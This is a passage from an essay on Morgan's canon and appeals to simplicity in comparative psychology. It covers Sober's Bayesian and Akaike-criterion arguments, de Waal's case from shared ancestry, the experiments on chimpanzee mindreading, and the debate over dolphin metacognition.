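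This reason concerns how animal populations are structured, and it no longer applies where biologists find that the conditions do hold, as Wilson and others argued for many insects. It also has nothing in common with the reason for preferring an evolutionary tree with fewer changes. Sober compares this with Aristotle's point that what makes someone a good general need not be what makes someone a good flute player. So a psychologist who prefers explanations based on trial and error needs a reason that applies to animal minds, and can't just point out that simplicity has served biologists well.

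In 2016, the philosopher Mike Dacey used Sober's view to deal with conflicts between parsimony claims in comparative psychology. *Adjudicating and Interpretating Morgan's Canons*, a 2022 conference talk, lists processes, energetic demands, structures and inputs among the different things that Dacey says these claims are about. Dacey proposes reading each parsimony claim as a claim that one model is more plausible given some background theory. When two claims conflict, we can then ask how well supported their background theories are and how strongly each theory favours its model.

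For example, someone might say that trial and error is the simpler explanation of the chimpanzee's behaviour because it uses less energy. On Dacey's approach, they would need evidence that empathy uses appreciably more energy, and that this makes it less likely to have evolved. Someone who says that empathy is simpler because it requires fewer evolutionary changes would need evidence that such changes are rare. We can't convert calories into evolutionary changes, but both can affect how probable it is that chimpanzees feel empathy, and we can compare those effects.

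*Adjudicating and Interpretating Morgan's Canons* similarly proposes weighing conflicting claims by how well justified they are and how far the evidence leaves the matter open. Both proposals seem sensible, but neither can yield a verdict without a good background theory. Voudouris notes a shortage of precise theory in comparative psychology, so psychologists who follow Dacey may often have to conclude that they can't yet tell.

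### De Waal on shared ancestry

The primatologist Frans de Waal uses the evolutionary measure of simplicity to argue for higher explanations of ape behaviour. He coined the word "anthropodenial" for the mistake of denying that animals have traits they share with humans. Sober (2026) gives an argument of this kind in *Ockham's Razor*. Humans and chimpanzees both comfort their young, and humans do so because they feel empathy. We might infer that their most recent common ancestor also comforted its young out of empathy, and therefore that chimpanzees do too. On this view, empathy had to evolve only once, whereas if chimpanzees have some other reason, evolution had to produce two different mechanisms for the same behaviour.

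The count favors de Waal's explanation only if the chimpanzee's mechanism would have had to evolve separately. Suppose trial-and-error learning is much older than either species, the common ancestor learned to comfort its young this way, and empathy appeared later, among our own ancestors. That history requires one new mechanism, and so does a history in which the common ancestor already felt empathy. Whether de Waal's explanation is simpler therefore depends partly on where the lower process came from.

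Sober accepts that de Waal's explanation is simpler if simplicity means cladistic parsimony. But he denies that this alone makes it more probable than not that chimpanzees have the trait. He says "something more modest" is true, namely that a trait's presence in humans raises the probability that chimpanzees have it.

We can see the difference with some illustrative numbers. Suppose the common ancestor had a probability of 0.1 of feeling empathy. Suppose also that each of the two lineages has a probability of 0.9 of ending up in the same state as the ancestor, whether that is having empathy or lacking it, and that the lineages change independently. Before we consider humans, the probability that chimpanzees feel empathy is:

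0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

The first term covers an ancestor with empathy that passed it on, and the second covers an ancestor without empathy whose chimpanzee descendants gained it. The probability that humans feel empathy is also 0.18, by the same calculation. The probability that both species do is:

0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.09

Once we know that humans feel empathy, the probability that chimpanzees do is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5.

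The human trait is good evidence for empathy in chimpanzees. It raises the probability from 0.18 to 0.5, and by the law of likelihood it favours empathy by about 4.6 to 1. But chimpanzees are still as likely to lack empathy as to have it. Sober (2026) describes this as the difference between making a hypothesis more plausible and making it plausible in absolute terms.

The result also depends on the assumptions. If the ancestor's probability of having empathy is 0.01 rather than 0.1, the probability that chimpanzees have it starts at 0.108 and rises only to about 0.17. If we keep the ancestor at 0.1 but make each lineage 99% likely to keep its ancestor's state, the probability for chimpanzees again starts at 0.108 but rises to about 0.91. Each possible history has the same number of evolutionary changes in both cases, so we can't decide which result to believe by counting changes.

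De Waal could reply that this leaves out half of his evidence, since chimpanzees also behave as humans do. Suppose that chimpanzees with empathy would comfort their young with a probability of 0.9, and chimpanzees without it with a probability of 0.3. Seeing them do it then raises the probability of empathy from 0.5 to 0.75. But if chimpanzees without empathy would learn the behaviour by trial and error with a probability of 0.8, the figure rises only to about 0.53. How strongly the shared behaviour supports empathy depends on how probable that behaviour is under the lower explanation.

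De Waal's argument works against a rule that treats all species alike. Our own empathy is some evidence that chimpanzees have empathy too, but much weaker evidence that honeybees do, because their lineage separated from ours far earlier. A psychologist who prefers the lower explanation equally strongly for both species is ignoring relevant evidence. But the argument doesn't justify assuming that chimpanzees have empathy until someone disproves it.

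### Can one measure be privileged?

Since the measures disagree, appealing to simplicity alone can't justify the canon. Someone could favour either trial and error or empathy by choosing a different measure. But a defender of the canon can reply that perhaps psychologists should judge simplicity by the sophistication of the process and disregard the other measures.

The defender would then need to explain why. If "simpler" just means "less sophisticated", lower explanations are simpler by definition. But then preferring simpler explanations means preferring less sophisticated processes, which is the canon itself. The success of simple theories in other sciences doesn't support that preference, because those theories are simple in other ways.

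A defender might instead measure simplicity by the number of processes, since probability theory gives this some support. The claim that a chimpanzee learns by trial and error can't be less probable than the claim that she learns by trial and error and also feels empathy, because the second claim includes the first. Sober calls the resulting advice the "razor of silence". If you have evidence for learning and none for empathy, you can assert that she learns and say nothing about empathy.

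Following the Conservative Canon means going further and concluding that the chimpanzee lacks empathy, a step Sober calls the "razor of denial". To assess it, we have to compare the claim that the chimpanzee learns and has empathy with the claim that it learns but lacks empathy, and neither claim includes the other. If all chimpanzees can learn by trial and error, the two claims are equally probable on the first set of numbers above. Voudouris reports that the philosopher Tobias Starzak has made the same objection to similar arguments about evolution.

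Morgan had a better reason for giving priority to sophistication. Clatterbuck and Sober trace his argument to the assumptions that an organism with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it provides a new adaptive advantage. If trial and error already leads animals to comfort infants, empathy would add no advantage there, so the comforting gives us no reason to think that empathy evolved.

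This is a real argument, but it relies on claims about evolution. It is also limited, because empathy might have helped chimpanzees in another way, such as in forming alliances, and then also led them to comfort their young. To apply the argument, a psychologist would need to know what else empathy could do for a chimpanzee. Other defenders appeal to how common lower processes are among animals, which is a claim about prior probabilities and needs its own evidence.

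A more cautious defender could give up the general rule and use the canon only in particular cases. An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that if researchers know a species is capable of associative learning, the canon may require them to rule out that explanation before inferring something more sophisticated. This can be reasonable because they have evidence for the lower process. But the entry also says that we might accept that chimpanzees have human-like causal learning as well as associative learning, because they are so closely related to us. In both cases, evidence about the species justifies the preference, and in the second it favours the higher explanation.

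Voudouris thinks simplicity is still useful for coming up with hypotheses, though researchers shouldn't use it to choose between them. Researchers had studied the memory of food-storing birds for at least two decades before Brea and colleagues published their associative model. Looking for a process that needs less computation, or less experience, can help researchers find such alternatives sooner. In the survey he and his colleagues published in 2025, around half of respondents said that the canon or the distinction between association and cognition was useful for designing control experiments. Disagreement between the measures helps here, because researchers who use different measures will think of different explanations to test. For example, someone who thinks of trial and error could check whether chimpanzees who have never handled an infant comfort their first infant as soon as it screams.

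## When a simpler model of behaviour is better supported

Simplicity counts in a model's favour when it means having fewer adjustable parameters, which are numbers estimated from data. A model with more parameters can fit past observations more closely. But some of what it fits may be noise, accidents of the sample that won't recur, and it may then predict new observations worse than a simpler model would.

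In *Parsimony and models of animal minds*, Sober invents data about a chimpanzee's choices. He took the idea from studies by Silk and colleagues in 2005 and Jensen and colleagues in 2006, which found chimpanzees indifferent to whether others were fed. At mealtimes, the chimpanzee can send food to itself and a neighbour, to itself alone, to the neighbour alone, or to neither, all with the same effort. It makes these choices 49%, 46%, 3% and 2% of the time.

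Suppose the percentages come from 100 meals. In a selfish model, the chimpanzee cares only about its own food, so it feeds the neighbour half the time by chance. The model has one adjustable parameter, how often the chimpanzee feeds itself, and the best estimate is 95%. A second model allows for concern about the neighbour and gives each of the four choices its own probability. It has three adjustable parameters, because the four probabilities must add up to 100%, and it fits the data exactly. But the gap between 49% and 46% may be due to chance, and the second model predicts the same gap in the next 100 meals.

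### The Akaike criterion

In the 1970s, the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to weigh a model's fit against its number of parameters. In the form Sober uses, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) gives each model a score:

score = log-likelihood − number of adjustable parameters

To find the log-likelihood, we set the parameters to the values that make the data most probable, and take the natural logarithm of the probability that the model then gives the data. The model with the higher score is better. (Statisticians usually multiply the score by −2, so that lower is better.)

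The selfish model has a log-likelihood of −89.2 and scores −90.2. The second model has a log-likelihood of −89.0 and scores −92.0, so the selfish model scores higher despite fitting slightly worse. If 10,000 meals had produced the same percentages, the second model would fit better by nearly 15 points and would be much better supported, because chance would rarely produce such a gap over so many meals.

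The score estimates a model's predictive accuracy, which is how well the model will predict new data after being fitted to the old data. Akaike proved that this estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many samples. It can still be too high or too low for any one sample, so a small difference between two models' scores is weak evidence that one predicts better than the other.

The proof assumes that the new data come from the same source as the old, that the sample is large enough for the parameter estimates to scatter in roughly a bell curve, and that each parameter has a single best estimate. Sober explains the last condition with a graph that has only one data point. Infinitely many straight lines pass through that point, so no single line fits best. A model therefore needs more observations than parameters, and statisticians advise having far more.

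A model can predict well without being true. Perhaps no chimpanzee is perfectly indifferent to its neighbour, but a model that assumes indifference may still predict better than one that includes a very slight concern estimated from 100 meals. The best model can also depend on what we want to predict. Jensen and colleagues pooled the choices of six chimpanzees and found no concern for others, but two of the six showed possible signs of it. The model that best predicts the group might therefore not be the best one for those two animals.

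AIC treats all parameters the same, whether they stand for higher or lower processes. Sober uses this to revise the preference for lower explanations. Suppose one model has parameters only for lower processes, and another has the same parameters plus some for a higher process. If they fit equally well, the first is better. But if including a higher process reduces the total number of parameters, simplicity favours the higher explanation.

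### Do chimpanzees know what a rival can see?

Sober applies this to the dispute over whether chimpanzees are mindreaders. The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Hayley Clatterbuck* (2015) quotes the philosopher Robert Lurz's definitions of the two hypotheses. The mindreading hypothesis is that chimpanzees have concepts of mental states, such as seeing, and use them to predict what others will do. The behaviour-reading hypothesis is that they lack these concepts and predict others' behaviour from what they know about how it varies with observable circumstances.

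Fitzpatrick's *The Primate Mindreading Controversy* describes the main experiments. In 1996, Povinelli and Eddy found that chimpanzees begged for food as often from a person with a bucket over her head as from one who could see them. Hare, Call and Tomasello suspected that the animals had not understood the task, since chimpanzees usually compete for food. In 2000, they put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room with two pieces of food, one visible to both animals and the other hidden from the dominant by a barrier. Dominant chimpanzees take whatever food they can and punish subordinates who challenge them. When the experimenters opened the doors, giving the subordinates a slight head start, the subordinates tended to go for the hidden piece. They did so even when the dominant's door stayed shut until they had chosen, so they weren't just reacting to its movements.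 When the barrier was transparent, they showed no such preference.

In a second study, in 2001, subordinates were more willing to go for food if the dominant had not watched an experimenter hide it, or if the experimenters replaced a dominant that had watched with one that had not. Hare and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees know something about what others see and have seen.

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, reply that a subordinate could succeed without any concept of seeing, just by expecting that a dominant who was present and facing the food will go after it, and that one who was absent probably won't. A mindreader would need this knowledge of behaviour too, because it can only work out what a rival has seen from where the rival was and which way it faced. The mindreading hypothesis therefore requires chimpanzees to have both knowledge of behaviour and ideas about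 minds, while the behaviour-reading hypothesis requires only knowledge of behaviour. Povinelli and Vonk doubt that more experiments of this kind would help: "Control will chase control with no end in sight".

Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, also appeal to something like simplicity, but to support mindreading. They accept that some behavioural rule could explain each result, but argue that most of these rules explain only one experiment. An animal that only read behaviour would therefore need many rules, whereas an understanding of what others see would explain all the results. They add that there is rarely any evidence that the animals had the experience needed to learn the rules.

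Fitzpatrick thinks the animals' past experience matters more than the number of rules. If chimpanzees have rarely met transparent barriers, a behaviour-reader has had little chance to learn how rivals act around them. A mindreader could work it out from its own experience of seeing through the barrier. This is a good argument for mindreading, but only if there is evidence that transparent barriers were new to the chimpanzees.

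### Counting links and counting parameters

Tomasello and Call's appeal to unity resembles an earlier argument in Andrew Whiten's *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?* (1996). Whiten's argument uses the idea of an intervening variable, an internal state, such as thirst, that comes between a stimulus and a response. Heat, exercise, dry food and salty food can each lead an animal to drink more, search for water, work harder to get it and put up with a bitter taste. Connecting each of the four causes directly to each of the four responses takes 16 links. If the causes all produce thirst, and thirst produces all the responses, we need only 8.

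Similarly, an observer might explain how chimpanzees respond to barriers, turned backs and absent rivals by a single internal state, the belief that the rival hasn't seen something. This reduces the number of links in the model only if there are several cues and several responses. With one cue and one response, the internal state requires two links instead of one.

However, AIC counts a model's parameters, and the number of parameters may differ from the number of links. In Sober's example from genetics, many genes may affect whether an animal survives, but if each favourable variant raises the chance of survival by the same amount, a model needs only two parameters, one for the baseline and one for that amount. Similarly, 16 links of equal strength could share a single parameter.

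Sober therefore writes out models for Hare and colleagues' experiments. His mindreading model has two parameters: how often a subordinate takes food that it believes the dominant has seen, and how often it takes food that it believes the dominant has not seen. His behaviour-reading model has six parameters, one pair each for opaque barriers, transparent barriers, and whether the dominant was present when the food was hidden. It scores better than the mindreading model only if its log-likelihood is more than 4 points higher, meaning that it makes the data more than about 55 times as probable. Sober says only that the mindreading model may turn out to score better.

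Suppose one model explains a set of results by a shared internal state, and another explains them by separate links from cues to responses.

| Model | Log-likelihood | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared state (higher) | −52 | 3 | −55 |
| Separate links (lower) | −51 | 5 | −56 |

When both models are fitted, the data are about 2.7 times as probable under the separate-links model as under the shared-state model, so the law of likelihood favours the separate-links model. But that ratio would have to exceed about 7.4 to justify the model's two extra parameters. The shared-state model, which is the higher explanation, therefore scores better because it is simpler, though by only one point.

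Sober's parameter count relies on a strong assumption. Experimenters can see where the barriers are but not what the subordinate believes. To estimate the parameters, Sober therefore assumes that the circumstances determine the belief, so that a subordinate always believes a rival has not seen food behind an opaque barrier.

Povinelli and Vonk could also object that the mindreading model leaves out beliefs about behaviour, which even a mindreader must have. Sober answers that a model doesn't need a parameter for everything that must be present. A chimpanzee can't think without getting energy from its food, but a model of its thinking doesn't need parameters for digestion. And if the circumstances always produce the beliefs about behaviour, and these always produce the belief about what the rival saw, including the beliefs about behaviour adds no parameters to estimate.

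In his 2015 book, however, Sober gives the mindreading hypothesis an extra adjustable parameter, which makes it the more complex of the two. So even the parameter count depends on how someone chooses to model each hypothesis.

### The chimpanzee's own model

Hayley Clatterbuck argues in *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015) that Sober's approach does not adequately answer Povinelli and Vonk. She instead applies model selection to the mental models that chimpanzees themselves use to predict one another. Like a statistician, a subordinate chimpanzee must predict a new event from the limited number it has seen.

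Suppose a subordinate animal has watched rivals four times in each of three situations: when food was behind rocks, when it was behind trees, and when the rival was away as the food was hidden. The rivals left the food alone every time except once at the rocks. If the animal keeps a separate rule for each situation, that exception lowers its estimate of the chance that a rival will leave food alone at the rocks from 100% to 75%. If it treats all three situations as cases of a rival that hasn't seen the food, the exception lowers its estimate only to about 92%, because the estimate is based on all twelve events. Accidents would mislead an animal with the second model less often, and it would have some basis for predicting what a rival would do at a new kind of barrier.

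Clatterbuck concludes that mindreading models could give an animal an adaptive advantage. This helps to answer a complaint by Povinelli and Vonk that nobody had specified what an animal could do by representing mental states that it could not do by representing behaviour. But the advantage depends on rivals behaving similarly in all three situations. If they searched behind trees but not behind rocks, separate rules would eventually predict better. And even if mindreading would be useful to chimpanzees, it may not have evolved in them.

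### Why one response is not enough

Another way to test for a shared state is to look for a correlation it would produce. Sober compares several causal models. In the first, a stimulus causes a belief about behaviour, which causes a belief about a mind, which causes the response. The second omits the belief about a mind, and the third omits both beliefs, so that the stimulus causes the response directly. Data on one kind of response can't distinguish between these models.

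For example, suppose a chimpanzee is stealing food from a human, and half the time it thinks she might notice. When it has this thought, it takes the concealed route 90% of the time. When it doesn't, it picks between the concealed route and another route at random. Overall, it takes the concealed route 70% of the time, but a direct link from stimulus to response with a strength of 70% would produce the same figure.

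Two responses can provide more evidence than one. Suppose the chimpanzee chooses first between an opaque and a clear tunnel, then between a quiet and a noisy door, and that the same thought, if the chimpanzee has it, guides both choices. It will choose the quiet door about 76% of the time after choosing the opaque tunnel, but only about 57% of the time after choosing the clear one. If separate links produce the two choices, it will choose the quiet door 70% of the time, whichever tunnel it chose. The set-up is the same every time, so it can't explain such a correlation. An experimenter would still need well over a hundred pairs of choices to detect a difference of this size reliably.

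Sober based his test on two experiments by Melis, Call and Tomasello, reported in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) conceal visual and auditory information from others* (2006). A human sat in a booth with a piece of food on either side, and could pull the food out of reach if a chimpanzee tried to take it. In the first experiment, the chimpanzees could approach unseen, but then had to reach through either a clear tunnel or an opaque one. They preferred the opaque tunnel. Fitzpatrick reports that they did so from the first trial, and that the preference disappeared when the human put down the food and walked away. In the second experiment, both tunnels were clear and the human looked away, but one tunnel made a loud noise when opened. The chimpanzees preferred the silent one.

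The results suggest that chimpanzees can avoid being seen or heard. But the chimpanzees may have learned two separate rules, that stealing works when nobody has a clear view and that it works when there is no noise. In *Snipping or Editing?*, Andrews (2016) describes Sober's proposed test, which gives each chimpanzee both tasks, one straight after the other. Its two choices should be positively correlated if it is a mindreader, but not if it is a behaviour-reader with two unconnected rules, because a mindreader that forms a belief about what the human can see should be more likely to form one about what she can hear.

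This test is better than counting rules, but it works only if the chimpanzee sometimes has the relevant thought and sometimes doesn't. If the set-up always produced the thought, the chimpanzee would choose each concealed route 90% of the time, and neither choice would help us predict the other. When Sober counted parameters for Hare and colleagues' experiments, he assumed that the circumstances always determine what the chimpanzee believes. Under that assumption, a researcher could not expect the correlation here.

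The correlation could also arise because a chimpanzee may be more alert or cautious on some days than on others, and then do better at both tasks. Sober describes how psychologists dealt with a similar problem in child development. At around 18 months, children begin to sort objects into categories and to ask for the names of everything. They also begin to solve problems with hidden objects and to use the word "gone". The changes are correlated within each pair but not between the pairs, which counts against a general improvement in memory or attention as the explanation. Researchers could similarly give chimpanzees a third task in which concealment doesn't matter. If alertness explains the correlation, performance on the third task should be correlated with performance on the other two.

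### Is the shared state about minds?

Andrews raises a harder objection, that a behaviour-reader could have a unifying concept too. She suggests detection, which for her means only responding to a feature of the surroundings. Litmus paper detects acid in this sense without having a mind. A chimpanzee might have learned that it keeps food when rivals don't detect it, as when it hides behind a rock or suppresses its usual food call. It would then choose the opaque tunnel and the quiet door for the same reason, and its choices would be correlated just as a mindreader's would. Sober accepts that his test could not distinguish the hypotheses if the behaviour-reader's rules were connected like this. The two models might also have the same number of parameters, and then AIC would not favour either.

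Povinelli and Vonk had proposed a different kind of test, based on a suggestion by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. A chimpanzee tries on a red bucket that leaves it in darkness and a blue one that it can see through. Then, for the first time, it meets people wearing the buckets. If it begs only from the person in the blue bucket, Povinelli and Vonk would be highly confident that it thinks of that person as seeing, because it has had no chance to learn how people wearing either bucket behave.

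Andrews does not think this settles the question, because the chimpanzee might have learned only that it can't do things in the red bucket, and might expect the same of others. She reports that chimpanzees passed a version of this test with goggles in a 2015 study by Karg and colleagues, and that ravens passed one in 2016. A sceptic could still explain both results without mentioning sight.

But the sceptic's concept has to cover more each time. It must now apply to barriers, turned heads, noisy doors and goggles, and guide the animal in new situations. Fitzpatrick doubts that anyone can describe a purely behavioural concept this broad that isn't really a mental concept. Andrews argues that we should separate knowledge of behaviour from knowledge of minds less sharply, since in certain cases knowing the regularities in behaviour just is knowing about mental states. If she is right, a chimpanzee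 with a broad enough concept of detection already has a concept of a mental state, and the remaining disagreement among researchers is only about what to call it.

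## Whether lower explanations start out more probable

When the evidence is equally likely under a higher and a lower explanation, a defender of Morgan's canon can still argue that the lower one was more probable to begin with. If trial and error was four times as probable as understanding before the passer-by saw Tony open the gate, it is still four times as probable afterwards. This is probably the best remaining defence of the canon, since the defender doesn't need a measure of simplicity and only has to show that lower processes have higher prior probabilities.

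Sober doubts that simplicity itself could show that lower explanations start out more probable. He thinks prior probabilities rank third at best, behind likelihoods and predictive accuracy, in justifying appeals to simplicity, except in one special case he considers uncontroversial.

### What the conjunction rule allows

The special case is the rule behind the razor of silence, that a claim can't be less probable than its conjunction with another:

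Pr(A) ≥ Pr(A and B)

The claim that Tony can learn by trial and error is at least as probable as the claim that he can learn this way and also understands latches.

But the rule is neutral between higher and lower processes. It also implies that "Tony understands latches" is at least as probable as "Tony understands latches and can learn by trial and error". The rule favours whichever claim commits us to less. "Tony opened the gate by some mental process or other" is more probable than any explanation specific enough to be worth publishing.

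To get a result about lower processes, we need to add the assumption that any animal with the higher process also has the lower one. The lower process must then be at least as probable as the higher. This assumption is safe for some pairs of processes. For example, an animal can't think about its own mental states unless it has some.

Even so, the result falls short of the Conservative Canon's conclusion that the animal lacks the higher process. Suppose that all dogs can learn by trial and error, and that there is a probability of 0.7 that dogs also understand latches. (The figures are only illustrative.)

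| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Dogs can learn by trial and error | 1 |
| Dogs understand latches | 0.7 |
| Dogs can learn by trial and error but don't understand latches | 0.3 |

Dogs certainly have the lower process, but it is not certain that they have the higher one. Even so, they are more than twice as likely to have both as to have only the lower one.

### Silence and denial

The first row of this table corresponds to Sober's razor of silence and the third to his razor of denial. He considers only the razor of silence unproblematic. With the figures above, a psychologist who says that dogs learn by trial and error and says nothing about whether they understand latches is certain to be right, while one who denies that dogs understand latches is probably wrong.

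The razor of silence gives some support to the Restraining Canon, under which a psychologist declines to accept the higher explanation. The Conservative Canon depends on the razor of denial. A psychologist could move from the first canon to the second without noticing, because "there is no reason to think that dogs understand latches" is easily taken to mean "dogs don't understand latches". But the second statement is itself a claim about dogs, and under the razor of silence we shouldn't assert it without evidence.

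A dog that understands latches may still open a particular gate out of habit. Suppose the probability that dogs understand latches is 0.7, and that dogs with this understanding open familiar latches out of habit half the time. The probability that understanding produced a particular opening is then 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the probability that habit produced it is 0.65. The lower explanation is therefore more probable for this one act, even though dogs probably do understand latches.

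Steward (2018), in *Morgan's Canon*, explains that Morgan's rule applies to types of action, such as the way some birds pretend to have a broken wing to lead predators away from the nest. Morgan was not much concerned with single acts. He thought that if we already know an animal has both the higher and the lower faculty, which one it used on a given occasion is "a purely individual matter" of little importance. A psychologist might defend the canon by saying that when dogs open familiar gates, they probably do so out of habit most of the time. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that dogs lack understanding.

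### Morgan's argument from evolution

Morgan justified his canon with an argument from evolution. Romanes had also argued from evolution, but for a more generous view of animal minds. According to Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, he thought Darwin's theory predicted that animal minds are continuous with human minds, and he collected his anecdotes to document that continuity.

Morgan agreed that the human mind had evolved from animal minds, and he considered three ways a dog's mind might compare with a human's. The dog might have every human faculty up to a certain level and none above it. It might have all the human faculties, each to a lesser degree. Or each faculty might vary separately, so that a dog could surpass us in one and fall far behind in another. Morgan thought the third possibility, which he called the method of variation, fitted natural selection best. On this view, a given animal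 may be at a stage where some higher faculties have not yet evolved from their lower precursors. In a passage Thomas quotes, Morgan concludes that we are therefore "logically bound not to assume" such faculties until there are good reasons to think they exist.

As it stands, this is an argument for withholding judgement. If faculties vary separately from one species to another, a dog may or may not have reason, and the method of variation doesn't tell us which is more probable. In a 1998 chapter quoted by Steward, Sober similarly objected that the canon seems to license inferences where "the proper conclusion is that no inferences can be drawn". Steward also quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who wrote in 1999 that nothing favours either kind of explanation in advance, and that to find out which is true "you just have to go and look".

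Clatterbuck and Sober now find a better argument in Morgan's two assumptions, that higher faculties require lower ones and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. They call the argument good, but they mainly want to show where it belongs in Morgan's larger framework, rather than to defend it or the canon.

Applied to reasoning in dogs, the two assumptions suggest an argument like this:

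1. A dog that could reason could also learn by trial and error.
2. Reasoning would therefore have evolved in dogs only if it gave them some advantage that trial and error did not.
3. Trial and error is enough to explain everything we have seen dogs do.
4. So nothing we have seen dogs do reveals an advantage that could have led reasoning to evolve.
5. So we have no reason to suppose that it did.

Premise 3 covers everything we have seen dogs do, so nobody can object that reasoning evolved because it helped dogs with some other activity we have observed. But it is much harder to establish than a claim about gates.

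This conclusion still only justifies saying nothing about whether dogs can reason. Showing that they probably can't takes a further step. By the second assumption, reasoning can't have evolved in dogs unless it would have given them an added advantage. The probability that dogs can reason is therefore the probability that reasoning would have been advantageous, multiplied by the probability that it evolved if so. If these are 0.4 and 0.5, the result is only 0.2 and denial seems sensible, but if they are 0.9 and 0.8, the result is 0.72. The assumption means that the prior probability that dogs can reason can't be higher than the probability that reasoning would have benefited them, which could be high or low depending on how dogs and their ancestors lived.

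The second assumption helps the canon more in another way. If reasoning evolved only because it let dogs do something new, dogs that can reason should sometimes do things that trial and error would rarely produce. Researchers who look hard for such behaviour and don't find it have evidence that dogs can't reason. Suppose the probability that dogs can reason starts at 0.7, and a long series of tests finds no sign of reasoning. If that result has a probability of 0.2 if dogs can reason and 0.95 if they can't, the probability that they can reason falls to about 0.33. If nobody has run the tests, the lack of positive results is certain whether or not dogs can reason, so the probability stays at 0.7.

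So a lack of evidence for a higher process can justify denying it, but this inference rests on evidence, and Morgan's canon adds nothing to it. The inference is stronger the more thoroughly researchers have looked for the process.

The second assumption is open to doubt. A faculty might evolve as a by-product of something else, such as a larger brain needed for other reasons. A species might also keep a faculty that was useful to its ancestors but is of little use now. In either case, animals could have the faculty but show few signs of it in ordinary life, so failing to find those signs would be weaker evidence that they lack it.

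### How common are lower processes?

Fitzpatrick reports a more direct argument from Sara Shettleworth, who suggested in 2012 that the canon makes sense insofar as it leads psychologists to prefer processes they already know to be widespread in nature. Her examples are habituation, in which an animal gradually stops reacting to a harmless, repeated event, and classical conditioning, in which it comes to respond to one event as a sign of another. More sophisticated processes are likely to be much rarer.

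A higher explanation can be probable even when lower processes are common. In the table above, trial-and-error learning had a probability of 1, and dogs still probably understood latches. Shettleworth's argument depends instead on whether the higher process is rare. If it is, the argument is like the sound reasoning that Eve probably doesn't have the rare skin disease she tested positive for.

Doctors learn how common a disease is by counting patients, but psychologists have no comparable count of the species that can reason or think about their own minds. The canon can also distort such a count. Suppose researchers test 20 species for some higher process. They find clear signs of it in 2 species and clear signs of its absence in 3, and the other 15 results fit either explanation. If they follow the Conservative Canon, they record all 15 as lacking the process, which then seems to occur in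 2 species out of 20, or 10%. If they leave out the undecided cases, they get 2 out of 5, or 40%, which is also a poor estimate because it comes from only five species. But anyone who defends the canon by using the 10% as the prior for the next species is reasoning in a circle, because that figure came from applying the canon.

Fitzpatrick objects for a different reason. He says Shettleworth's argument begs the question because we don't know how much of animal behaviour associative learning explains. He cites Randy Gallistel, who has long argued that traditional models of associative learning can't account even for the standard conditioning experiments, and that much richer information-processing models do better.

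This objection weakens Shettleworth's argument without refuting it. Gallistel's view concerns what happens inside animals when they learn, so it doesn't challenge the fact that researchers can condition a great many kinds of animal. If he is right, the process behind this widespread learning is more sophisticated than the canon's defenders usually assume, and they can't take for granted that their lower explanation refers to something familiar. But that doesn't make metacognition any more common. Shettleworth could restate her argument in terms of whatever process lets so many animals learn from conditioning, and it would again depend on how rare the higher process is.

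### The dolphin's third paddle

Carruthers makes a more specific argument about metacognition (thinking about one's own mental states). The disputed experiments usually let an animal opt out of a difficult test. In one, published by J. David Smith and colleagues in 1995, a dolphin heard a tone and had to press one paddle if its pitch was 2,100 hertz and another if it was lower. A third paddle let him skip to an easier trial. He used it mainly for tones at or just below 2,100 hertz, where he was most likely to make a mistake, and he also hesitated more over those tones.

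People asked to do something like this might say they skipped a trial because they weren't sure. The higher explanation is that the dolphin skipped trials for the same reason, which means he was responding to a fact about his own mind, namely that he didn't know the answer.

On a lower explanation, the dolphin thinks only about tones and paddles. A very low tone gives him a strong tendency to press the "low" paddle. A tone close to 2,100 hertz gives him weak tendencies to press each of the first two paddles, and neither outweighs the attraction of an easier trial. Or he may have learned that tones in this narrow range often lead to mistakes and that the third paddle avoids them. In either case he can be uncertain, and act on his uncertainty, without thinking about being uncertain. Philosophers call such processes first-order because they represent the world and not the animal's own mental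 states.

Both explanations make it probable that the dolphin will press the third paddle for the difficult tones, so their prior probabilities matter. Fitzpatrick quotes a 2009 article in which Crystal and Foote use the canon to settle the issue. They say that if associative learning or habit "may account for" results like these, the burden of proof favours the first-order explanation. Carruthers goes further and provisionally concludes that animals lack metacognition. Fitzpatrick calls this kind of inference "armchair denialism", because it lets psychologists accept a lower explanation merely because they can think of one.

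That is a little unfair to Carruthers, who did give a reason for the default. Fitzpatrick himself reports Carruthers's argument that metacognition is probably rare in nature because it requires first-order reasoning to be in place already and makes extreme cognitive demands.

Metacognition requires first-order reasoning, but this shows only that it can't be more common than first-order reasoning. Nearly every animal that reasons could also think about its reasoning. The claim about cognitive demands is stronger, since a demanding ability presumably takes up brain tissue and energy that an animal could use for something else. But evolution often produces demanding traits when they are useful enough. Eyes, for example, are complex and use a lot of energy, yet they have evolved many times.

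Fitzpatrick makes this point about metacognition. Even if it is very demanding, it might turn out to be common because it gives animals some particular advantage, and research is at such an early stage that we have no idea how many species have it. One possible advantage is that an animal that can tell when it doesn't know where the food is, or whether a shadow is a predator, could stop and look again before it acts. But an animal might get much of this benefit from first-order uncertainty alone, if weak tendencies to act make it hesitate. So we would need to know what metacognition adds to hesitation, and the dolphin experiment leaves that same question open.

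Another experiment might do more to settle the matter than an argument about rarity, because each result changes the likelihoods, while a prior based on guesses about rarity stays as uncertain as the guesses. If the dolphin had learned only to avoid a narrow range of tones, that habit would not help him when he first had to sort shapes by size. If he had noticed his own uncertainty about the tones, he might use the third paddle for the difficult shapes straight away. A sceptic could suggest that he had learned to press the third paddle whenever he hesitated, and that would need another test.

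### Different priors for different species

Fitzpatrick accepts that what we know about a species, such as the complexity of its nervous system, its ecological niche and what its close relatives can do, can make a lower explanation more probable from the start. He thinks metacognition is probably too demanding for a fruit fly's tiny brain, for example. But he objects that the Conservative Canon gives lower explanations the same advantage in every case. Carruthers's argument from rarity, for instance, loses its force for primates closely related to humans, because humans have metacognition and their close relatives are more likely than other animals to share it.

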